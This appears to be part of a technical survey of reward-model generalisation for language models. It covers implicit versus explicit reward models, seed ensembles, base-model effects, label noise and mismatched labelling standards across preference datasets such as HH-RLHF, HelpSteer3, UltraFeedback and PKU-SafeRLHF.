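|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
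| RewardMATH (maths) | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths results fit the theory very well. Explicit and implicit models tie on held-out pairs but score 47 points apart on a second set of maths problems. The chat results are weaker support. Rewording lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, so the explicit models score higher there because they started higher. The paper argues that held-out chat pairs already express similar meanings in new words, which would explain the implicit models' low starting point. The paper does not explain why the implicit models scored 10 points higher after moving from chat to maths and code.

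"Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?" also rules out some other explanations. One popular idea was that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, and that writing is harder. To test this, both kinds of model were trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model recognised valid routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, even though it never produced a valid route itself. The earlier pattern also held when the explicit model used the average of all the answer's hidden states instead of the last one, and when π_ref was dropped from the implicit model's reward.

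The two kinds of model start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels, so neither poor pretraining nor bad labels can explain the gap between them. How a model computes its score determines which parts of its representation training can use. A reward model may therefore fail on rewordings even though its original hidden states placed them correctly.

### Models that differ only in their random seeds

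In an older experiment, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) changed only the random seed, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each network five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models performed almost equally well in-distribution. On a summarisation task, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when their scores were used to select summaries. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gave those picks 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. When picking the best of 16 summaries, two models from the same pretraining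 run agreed 57% of the time, and two from different runs agreed 40% of the time.

So pretraining affects how a reward model behaves on selected answers even when accuracy on the source barely changes. But the seed determined both the initial weights and which sample of the pretraining text each network saw, because training stopped before the end of the corpus. The experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

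Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether averaging several reward models would cancel their separate errors, and found that it partly did. Summaries that single large models picked from 64 candidates beat the unoptimised policy's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles of five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for ensembles of five pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share the errors of the models it judged. However, a separate language model that had not seen those preferences also ranked the pretraining ensembles first on this task.

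Using an ensemble did not remove errors that every member made. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble trained on helpfulness data, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the preference data, lists made up roughly 8% of the winning answers and 8% of the losing ones, so the labels did not obviously favour them. But all the members learned from the same preference pairs and from samples of the same corpus, and changing the seed reveals only errors that depend on it. An error common to every model could come from the labels, the corpus or the architecture.

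*UMM-RM* (2025) describes later work that looked for ensembles that need less computation, for example by attaching several heads to one backbone or averaging the weights of several reward models. But sharing a backbone removes the differences in pretraining that helped most in these experiments.

### How much does the base model matter?

Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the writing of their own base model. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (an open family derived from Llama) rank them. The answers differ in quality, but every reward model ranked the same ones, so their rankings can still be compared. Reward models built on each base ranked answers from that model or its family higher than the other reward models did. This difference persisted when they compared only reward models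 with the same training data. Training on the Tulu preference pairs also moved Tulu's answers higher in the rankings.

Reward models built on different base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters also scored differently on RewardBench 2 after training on the same preference data, a combination of the Tulu and Skywork pairs. Their averages ranged from 64.9 for plain Llama to 73.3 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen. The Qwen-based model scored 71.6 in maths, nearly 10 points above the one built on instruction-tuned Llama and also above a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it trailed the smaller Llama by almost 10 points in safety.

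These differences cannot all come from pretraining, because instruction-tuned Llama scored 7.9 points higher than plain Llama and the two share their pretraining. Instruction tuning usually involves human or machine judgements of its own, so models trained on the same preference data in the last stage may still have seen different judgements overall.

A higher reward model score did not guarantee a better policy. With the same preference pairs and training settings, a reward model built on Tulu scored 67.9 and one built on instruction-tuned Llama scored 72.9. Malik and colleagues used each to train a Tulu policy that started at 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. The Tulu reward model raised the policy's score to 60.4, while the Llama reward model raised it only to 54.5. They attributed this to the mismatch between the Llama reward model and the Tulu policy.

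The best of these base models is still almost 27 points short of a perfect score, and comparing the models can't separate the causes of the errors they share. Bad labels would lower every score, and so would a feature that every base model lacks. The 8.4-point range between the models therefore doesn't measure how much of the error representations cause.

The size of the base-model effect also depends on the data. With the Tulu pairs alone, instruction-tuned Llama scored 69.4 and instruction-tuned Qwen 63.7. Adding the Skywork pairs raised Llama by 3.4 points and Qwen by 9.6, which put Qwen half a point ahead. These are the best runs for each combination, so that lead means little, but the change from a 5.7-point deficit is harder to dismiss.

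## How wrong labels damage a reward model

The experiments of Malik and colleagues cannot show the effect of wrong labels alone, because adding the Skywork pairs changed the prompts and answers as well as the labels. A cleaner test keeps every pair and reverses the label on a random share of them. Random flips are the simplest kind of label noise, and a little algebra gives their effects almost exactly.

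### What random flips do

Suppose answer A beats answer B with probability p when the labels are clean, and that each label then flips with probability e. A label favours A if it started that way and did not flip, or started the other way and did. The probability of seeing a label for A is therefore

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If 25% of labels are flipped, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.65. Flips pull every probability towards 0.5, but none crosses it while the flip rate e is below 50%, so the better answer still wins most of the labels. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to learn the probability for each pair still learns the correct ranking, but its scores are closer together. At a 25% flip rate, no answer can win more than 75% of its labels, so the fitted scores of two compared answers can differ by at most ln 3, or about 1.1.

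There is an exception, because a reward model must give each answer one score. Suppose A's true score is 3 points above C's, B's is 1.4 above D's, and D's is 1.4 above C's. B is then 2.8 above C, so A is the better answer. If people compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C, flipping 25% of the labels shrinks the gap of 3 to 0.98 but each gap of 1.4 only to 0.62. The model then scores B about 1.25 above C, and therefore above A, however much data there is. A small share of direct comparisons between A and B would not fix this. But the problem only arises with a chain of comparisons among several answers to one prompt, so it can't occur in datasets with two answers per prompt.

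Wrong labels also increase the amount of data needed for training. If a fraction e of labels is flipped, and the true probability p that one response is preferred is near 0.5, each noisy label carries about (1 − 2e)² as much information about p as a clean one. Training therefore needs about four times as many pairs at 25% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. Lopsided pairs lose even more information. A pair with a true probability of 0.95 keeps only 6% at 25% flips, although learning which response wins such a pair takes much less information. In the theory from *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025), the number of examples needed for poorly separated data grows at least as fast as the same factor, 1/(1 − 2e)².

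Flipped labels in a test set make the differences between models look smaller. If a fraction e of the labels is flipped, and a model's mistakes are unrelated to the flips, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)a. The gap between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 25% of labels flipped, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 70% and 65%, and a perfect model scores 75%.

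Wrong test labels complicate any comparison of source and target accuracy, because the two test sets are rarely equally noisy. A model that is right 80% of the time on both would score 65% on a source test set with 25% of its labels flipped and 77% on a target test set with 5% flipped, so it would appear to gain 12 points from the shift. Yang and colleagues' reward models mostly scored higher on HHH-Alignment than on their source data, and noisy source labels may be part of the reason.

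### Why real errors are worse

Real error rates vary from pair to pair. Suppose labellers get 10% of easy pairs wrong and 85% of hard ones, and a fifth of the pairs are hard. The overall error rate is again 25%, but most labels on the hard pairs are wrong, so more labels of the same kind would make the model more confident in the wrong answer on those pairs.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the expected training loss on an input x as

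(1 − ρ(x))·L_clean + ρ(x)·L_wrong,

where ρ(x) is the error rate on that particular input. Where ρ(x) is high, the wrong labels dominate the training signal. Pan and colleagues expect this to happen on complex or ambiguous prompts, and they blame tired annotators, differing personal standards and language-model judges that favour long but factually wrong answers. They assert this clustering rather than measure it.

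A reward model can still rank answers correctly when label errors cluster on hard pairs. Im and Li also analyse uncertain labellers, who choose as if every true score difference were divided by a constant ω. These labellers make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but most labels still favour the better answer on every pair, and the true scores divided by ω fit the labels perfectly. The ranking fails when errors outnumber correct labels on some kind of pair, which is most likely when labellers share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers.

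Pan and colleagues estimated how common wrong labels are by running Cleanlab on five public datasets. Cleanlab is an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
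| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Flagged labels may still be correct, and the two highest rates look especially doubtful. Pan and colleagues treat each answer as a separate example with its own rating, but HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, records only which of two answers was preferred. The preferred answer in a weak pair can be worse than the rejected answer in a strong one, so some flags probably come from converting preferences into ratings rather than from labellers' mistakes. SHP, which draws its preferences from votes on Reddit, has the same problem. A dataset with a low rate can also contain wrong labels. If a language model makes the same kind of error throughout a dataset, a classifier trained on that dataset will tend to repeat the error rather than flag it.

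Im and Li cite earlier estimates of about 25–30% noise in HH-RLHF. That is lower than Cleanlab's figure, but random errors at that rate would still be enough to quadruple the data needed.

Researchers were linking label noise to distribution shift by 2024. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* had several reward models vote on each preference pair and used the votes to find labels that were probably wrong or ambiguous. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several fine-tuned reward models, aiming to make the combined model more reliable under both distribution shift and inconsistent labels. Both projects offered remedies, but measuring how much noise harms a reward model on a new distribution requires varying the amount of noise while holding everything else fixed.

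### What flips cost on the source and on new data

In one experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and replaced a share of the labels in the HelpSteer2 dataset with randomly drawn ones. HelpSteer2's annotators grade each comparison on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), and the reward model learns thresholds that convert a score difference into one of these levels. About three in seven of the random labels name the wrong winner and one in seven is a tie, so the share of labels reversed is well below the share replaced.

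| Labels redrawn | Labels reversed (approximate) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

With 25% of the labels redrawn at random, which reversed only about one in nine, the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points. Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at this noise level as matching the clean baseline, which is true of RM-Bench but not of RewardBench. The damage also varied by category. With half the labels redrawn, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs fell from 80.4% to 61.9%, while accuracy on safety pairs fell only from 89.7% to 87.8%. Individual figures are erratic, however, since reasoning accuracy was higher, at 72.4%, with three quarters of the labels redrawn.

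In a second experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down. Even when every label was moved, the RewardBench score was 84.6. They credit the learned thresholds for this result, but a simpler explanation is that moving a label one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie but can never reverse the winner.

Both benchmarks are out-of-distribution for HelpSteer2. On clean in-distribution data, Afsharrad and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the strength of each preference, and random noise made those predictions worse too. The two declines are not comparable because this measure differs from pairwise accuracy.

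Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models on Unified-Feedback with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped. The difference between the two sets of accuracies shows how many points an ordinary Bradley–Terry model lost because of the flips.

| Base model | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback (source) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
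|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The average loss is nearly the same on the source (2.7 points) and the targets (3.0). The losses on the targets vary much more, from almost nothing to nearly 9 points, and exceed the loss on the source in only five of twelve cases. If some of the held-out source labels are also wrong, the true loss on the source is larger than the measured loss. If a quarter of them were wrong, it would be twice as large, and noise would do more damage in-distribution than out of distribution.

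More data helped on the targets, where the average loss fell from 4.4 points with 40,000 pairs to 1.5 with 400,000. But on the source, 400,000 noisy pairs did little better than 40,000 clean ones. Gemma 2B scored 69.5 with the noisy pairs and 68.8 with the clean ones, and Gemma 2 2B scored 74.5 with both. Flips apparently reduce the effective amount of data by somewhat more than the factor of four that applies to evenly matched pairs, which is expected if many pairs are lopsided.

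These subtractions may not measure the effect of label noise alone. HHH-Alignment has only about two hundred comparisons, so chance can move a score by several points. The clean Gemma 2B figures are also identical to those that Yang and colleagues had published, so Duan and colleagues probably reused them. If so, the gap between clean and noisy may include differences between two training set-ups. That would explain why GRM, with 400,000 pairs, scored higher on HHH-Alignment when a quarter of the labels were flipped (83.3) than it did on clean labels (79.8).

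Duan and colleagues' method avoids this problem, because they must have trained both the clean and the noisy versions themselves. The method represents each answer by a small set of non-negative factors and scores it by their weighted sum. On Gemma 2B with 40,000 pairs, it scored 83.6 on HHH-Alignment with clean labels and 78.3 with noisy ones, while the ordinary model scored 70.3 with clean labels. Across both base models and both dataset sizes, flipped labels lowered its score by a little over 2 points on the source and a little under 2 on the targets, so here too noise did no more damage out-of-distribution. The method's lead came mostly from being a better reward model even with clean labels. Some of that lead may be due to its learning rate, which was five times the baseline's.

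Wrong labels can also do damage that accuracy doesn't show. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments that randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop few quality checks would detect. The average score gap between winners and losers shrank much faster. It halved at 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, and at 32.6% for Gemma 2 2B. The formula for flips predicts some shrinkage, because the probability that either answer is labeled the winner can't exceed 1 − e. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would not change which answer scores highest, but it would make the ranking more sensitive to small errors in the scores.

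Wrong labels also harm policies. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares language models trained by DPO on noisy labels with one trained on clean labels, using a Skywork reward model as the judge. The noisy-label models had a win rate of 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean the noise did no harm. The paper's own method gives less weight to pairs that look mislabelled, and 26–51% of that reduction in weight fell on pairs that had been flipped. This was only 1.7 to 2.6 times what chance would give, so even random errors are hard to locate.

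### Why some models tolerate noise better

The damage from a wrong label also depends on the representation. In Im and Li's theory, the hidden states of positive and negative examples cluster around two directions. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate on new examples stays close to zero until the flip rate comes within a small margin of 50%. With N examples, that margin is of order ((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N / N), where γ measures how tight the clusters are. Learning from loose clusters takes many more examples, because the required number also grows with 1/γ². These results cover only early training, before the loss has fallen far, so they don't apply to a model that has gone on to memorise the wrong labels.

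To test the theory, Im and Li trained Llama models on statements that do or don't express a given attitude, flipping from 0 to 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points. They used DPO and two related methods, all of which learn an implicit reward. For a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains with agents one cannot contact), the hidden states were well separated, and accuracy fell little until the noise was high. Accuracy fell sooner for a desire to remove safety precautions.

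They then kept the data fixed and changed the model. On the harder attitude, the distance between the average positive and negative hidden states was 3.3 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 5.1 for an 8-billion-parameter one and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model. Models with greater separation also tolerated more noise. This fits the idea that a model with a poor representation of a distinction needs more correct labels to learn it. It doesn't prove that separation was the cause, because there were only three models and they also differed in size and training. All the tests were in-distribution.

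The closeness of hidden states may also explain the losses on reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states on RewardBench. Gemma 2 2B lost 8.2 points on that benchmark, mostly because its reasoning accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.0%. The pattern is not reliable, though. With 400,000 pairs, Gemma 2B's reasoning accuracy was 6.6 points higher with flipped labels than without them.

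Pan and colleagues' experiments show how much harm label noise can do without changing the representation. They froze the language model and trained only a small three-layer network on its hidden states, with 20% of the labels flipped. Their method, SelectiveRM, looks for answers whose labels conflict with those of similar answers and leaves the worst conflicts out of training. They set the share left out to match Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate.

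On PKU-SafeRLHF, handling wrong labels better helped more than using a model ten times larger. A reward model trained the ordinary way on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B explained 64.8% of the variance in the clean test labels. Switching to the 72-billion-parameter version raised this to 68.6%, while keeping the smaller model and training with SelectiveRM raised it to 73.5%. The backbone was frozen, so all of the recoverable harm must have been in the small network on top. Again, the errors were random flips and the test data came from the source distribution, so the result may not carry over to biased labellers or to a new distribution.

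### From wrong labels to irrelevant features

Wrong labels could also harm the representation if the backbone is free to change. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) describes how this might happen in ordinary classifiers. A model can't fit a wrong label using the features that determine the correct one, so it has to use other features of the example. Each memorised error therefore puts some weight on irrelevant features. This does little harm in-distribution, where those features vary in all directions and their effects largely cancel, but the effects add up on a target distribution where the features all move together.

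Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier and a shift that changes only the irrelevant features. For an example that the classifier scores as positive, the probability that the shift reverses the decision is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with e here the base of natural logarithms and

Γ = m(τg − C/m)² / (2σ²M²).

The classifier uses m irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. Here g is how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest positive score. The bound applies when C ≤ τgm, so that the shift is strong enough to overcome the score. In the paper's simulations, fitting more wrong labels increased both the number of irrelevant features used and their weight.

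The simulations used 300 features, only one of which was relevant. With 20% label noise, adding training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more errors to memorise. Without noise, more data improved both. The drop in out-of-distribution accuracy also required the shift to be within about 45 degrees of the direction opposite the learned weights.

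They found the same reversal in images. In one experiment they trained more than 400 networks to recognise objects in satellite photographs, after introducing a correlation between the object and the region of the world. Higher in-distribution accuracy went with higher out-of-distribution accuracy among networks that fitted clean labels perfectly, but with lower out-of-distribution accuracy among those that fitted noisy labels perfectly. When early stopping or stronger regularisation kept the networks from fitting all the noisy labels, the relationship was positive again, though weaker. The reversal therefore depended on the networks memorising the noise.

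One limit on applying this to reward models is that their rankings depend on the difference between two scores. If a shift changes an irrelevant feature by the same amount in both answers, a linear model's ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the shift affects the answers differently, as it would if the losing answers in the target distribution were unusually long.

The other is that reward models may not memorise enough. Duan and colleagues trained for only two epochs, or passes through the data, and found that more data reduced the damage on the targets, the opposite of what happened in Sanyal and colleagues' simulations. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for five epochs, and their models fitted the training labels less well as the noise increased, whereas models that had memorised the wrong labels would have fitted all of the labels.

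The closest parallel in a reward model comes from *Aligning to Illusions*, where the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of swapped labels rose from 0 to 50%. The model seems to fall back on an irrelevant feature when the labels become unreliable. It cannot have learned the preference for long answers from a pattern in the labels at 50% swaps, because those labels carry no information about length or anything else. The preference may have been present in the pretrained model, with clean labels normally suppressing it.

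None of these experiments measures whether wrong labels change the hidden states more than correct ones do. Le and colleagues suspect that weak labels do, but a weak model's mistakes follow a pattern, unlike random flips. In one direct comparison, Puri and Prakash's medical experiment, the hidden states collapsed almost as much under harmless labels as under harmful ones.

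## When two datasets label by different standards

Annotators can label two datasets without mistakes and still disagree about which answers are better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Preferring either answer is reasonable, so annotators for two datasets could label this pair in opposite ways.

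More careful annotation would correct label noise but not this kind of label mismatch, because the annotators would give the same labels again. A model can also learn a different standard if it gets enough labels from the target, whereas random flips have no pattern to learn.

### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier trained on one distribution can do on another. A reward model is a classifier in this sense if its input is a pair of answers and its output is the one with the higher score. Leaving out a term for estimating d from a finite sample, the bound for a model h is

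target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The quantity ½d measures how far the inputs differ. It is the largest difference, over any two models in the class, between how often they disagree with each other on source pairs and how often they do on target pairs. It depends only on the inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error (source error plus target error) that any single model in the class can reach.

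To prove the bound, let h\* be the model that reaches λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree on the source. Their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

A better representation can lower λ by letting training reach models it couldn't reach before, but only down to a minimum set by the labels. If the same pair occurs in both datasets with opposite labels, every model gets it wrong in one of them. So if two datasets contain the same pairs but have opposite labels on 10% of them, λ is at least 0.10 for any network.

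When the datasets have no pairs in common, a flexible enough model could recognise which dataset a pair came from and apply that dataset's standard, which would bring λ close to zero. But a model trained only on source labels can't learn the second standard from them. In the bound, d rises as λ falls, because a model class that flexible contains models that agree on every source pair and disagree on every target pair.

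Suppose the two standards disagree on 10% of target pairs. A model that follows the source standard perfectly scores 90% on the target. If a model is only 80% accurate by the source standard, and its errors are independent of the disagreement, it scores

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The second product covers pairs on which the model is wrong by the source standard but right by the target standard. If the model's errors aren't independent of where the standards disagree, the score could be anywhere from 70%, if the errors all fall where the standards agree, to 90%, if they include every pair on which the standards disagree. Flipping 10% of the test labels at random would also give 74%, so we can't tell mismatched standards from random label noise by accuracy alone.

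Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling rules to differ little in practice. One of their examples was a spam filter, and people mostly agree about what spam is. Later work often makes a similar assumption. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 image models for *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They assumed that the relation between labels and images stays the same across distributions, and they modelled disagreement among labellers as noise. This is reasonable when labellers identify the shape of an object, but much less so when they judge the quality of an answer.

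Matching the feature distributions of the source and target does not solve the problem either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the distributions match and the source error is small, yet the model still fails on the target. The same can happen to a reward model. Suppose its representation keeps only which answer is longer, and the preferred answer is always the longer one in the source and the shorter one in the target. The features then have the same distribution in both datasets, but a model that gets every source pair right gets every target pair wrong.

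### How four datasets got their labels

The main preference datasets differ in who judged the answers and in what the judges were supposed to value.

| Dataset | Judge | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, mostly from Mechanical Turk | Their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful" |
| HelpSteer3 | More than 6,400 people hired through two firms, three to five per pair | Detailed guidelines with ranked criteria |
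| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Written scales from 1 to 5 for four qualities |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | More than 28 people working jointly with AI | Helpfulness and harmlessness separately, plus one overall choice |

Anthropic described how it collected HH-RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Workers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. A reward model that reproduced the workers' choices perfectly would therefore score about 63% against the researchers' labels,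 although some of that disagreement must be noise.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) left much less to intuition. Its guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Annotators could consider length only to break a tie. They could check facts with a search engine, and those who judged science or programming answers needed a relevant degree or work experience. A fluent but false answer could easily win in HH-RLHF but lose under these rules.

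Wang and colleagues also removed many of the cases where people disagree. They kept the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They also excluded unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 therefore gets little guidance on disputed pairs. HH-RLHF, by contrast, records one worker's choice on each pair and leaves out only the weakest preferences.

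This filtering makes annotators appear to agree more than they do. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.878 for the earlier HelpSteer2 preferences after similar filtering (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Zhang and colleagues restored the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs and got 0.389. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from direct comparisons and the second from differences between separate ratings of each answer.

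Even one dataset can mix standards. In HelpSteer3, one firm's annotators mostly called an answer "better", while the other firm's, who judged the multilingual pairs, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first firm may have trained its annotators to judge more strongly, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score four answers at a time for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the average of these scores and tested it on human preferences. Its accuracy was 66.7% on Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. When they added training data from Anthropic Helpful and two other human datasets, one of summaries and one from Reddit (SHP), accuracy rose by 4.3 points on Anthropic Helpful, 7.2 on the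 summaries and 5.3 on SHP. It rose by only 0.1 on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset that was in neither training mix.

Cui and colleagues take the WebGPT result as a sign of how well UltraFeedback transfers. A mismatch in labeling standards would also produce this pattern, since a model trained on one dataset's labels learns that dataset's standard, which helps little where the standard is different. But the added data contained the targets' kinds of prompts and answers as well as their labels, so the gains may have come from the prompts and answers.

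*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) separates standards that the other datasets combine. Each pair of answers has one ranking for helpfulness, another for harmlessness and a third that trades the two off. An answer that explains how to commit a crime can rank higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness without any annotator making a mistake. Anyone reporting a reward model's accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF therefore has to specify which ranking they used.

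### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement within datasets, using the individual judgements behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They counted a pair as divided if annotators chose different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. They then examined samples of the divided pairs by hand to identify why annotators disagreed, allowing more than one cause per pair.

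| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are differences in what people want. The last row concerns mistakes in the answers, but only some of those cases are labelling errors, because annotators may either miss a mistake or weigh it differently. The percentages are rough, since three of the researchers sorted 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately (κ of about 0.6).

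These figures describe annotators working on the same project. Annotators on two projects with separate instructions could disagree more, or less if both sets of guidelines were strict and happened to match. The causes of disagreement suggest where to look for mismatch between datasets, because guidelines can settle questions of length, formatting and refusals either way. They also undercut any estimate of label noise that counts every minority vote as an error.

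### One score for two groups

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer brief ones, and that each group picks its favoured style 90% of the time. The detailed answer then gets the label with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

A reward model trained on all the labels learns to score the detailed answer about 0.32 higher. It would learn the same gap if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose the detailed answer 58% of the time. So a small gap may mean that annotators have weak preferences or that they have strong preferences that conflict.

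Now suppose the proportions are reversed in the target, so 40% of labellers prefer detail and 60% prefer brevity. The trained model still ranks the detailed answer first, so its accuracy on these pairs drops from 58% to 42%, below chance, even though no individual has changed their mind and both groups are as reliable as before. A dataset's standard therefore depends on the mix of people who labelled it as well as on their instructions.

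Developers often replace individual labels with the majority's choice, which hides disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, some on combined judgements and others on every individual judgement. One model was trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

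Training a Bradley–Terry model on every individual MultiPref label lowered its average confidence from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with an agreed winner and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. Zhang and colleagues found that the model still treated divided pairs much like agreed ones. They separated the two better with a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number, which improved AUROC by 0.16 over standard models (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A developer can use such a model to find the pairs people dispute, but still has to decide whose preference to follow.

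Keeping the standards apart may also produce better policies. Ji and colleagues trained three language models on the single trade-off ranking and then on the separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings. The trained models beat their starting versions on helpfulness 81–84% of the time with the single ranking and 87–88% of the time with the separate rankings. Harmlessness also improved, by 0.4 to 5.7 points. However, the runs with separate rankings used a different training algorithm, which treats safety as a constraint, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

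### Relabelling with one judge

The direct way to isolate the effect of mismatched labelling standards is to have one judge relabel both datasets while leaving every prompt and answer unchanged. HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful would be a good test case. In Le and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels scored nearly 12 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than a model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. An experimenter would relabel the training and test pairs of both datasets, retrain both models and measure the gap again. If the gap fell to 3 points, different labelling would account for about three quarters of the original gap, and differences in prompts, answers and dataset size would account for the rest.

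Relabeling with a single judge also removes much of the original noise, so the gap could shrink even if the two standards had been identical. Adding random flips to the new labels would show how much noise matters. If the judge preferred longer answers, both models would learn its rule easily, and the gap would close without revealing much about the original labels. A language model used as the judge might also apply different standards to different kinds of prompt, which would bring the mismatch back. Repeating the test with several judges would help with both of these problems.

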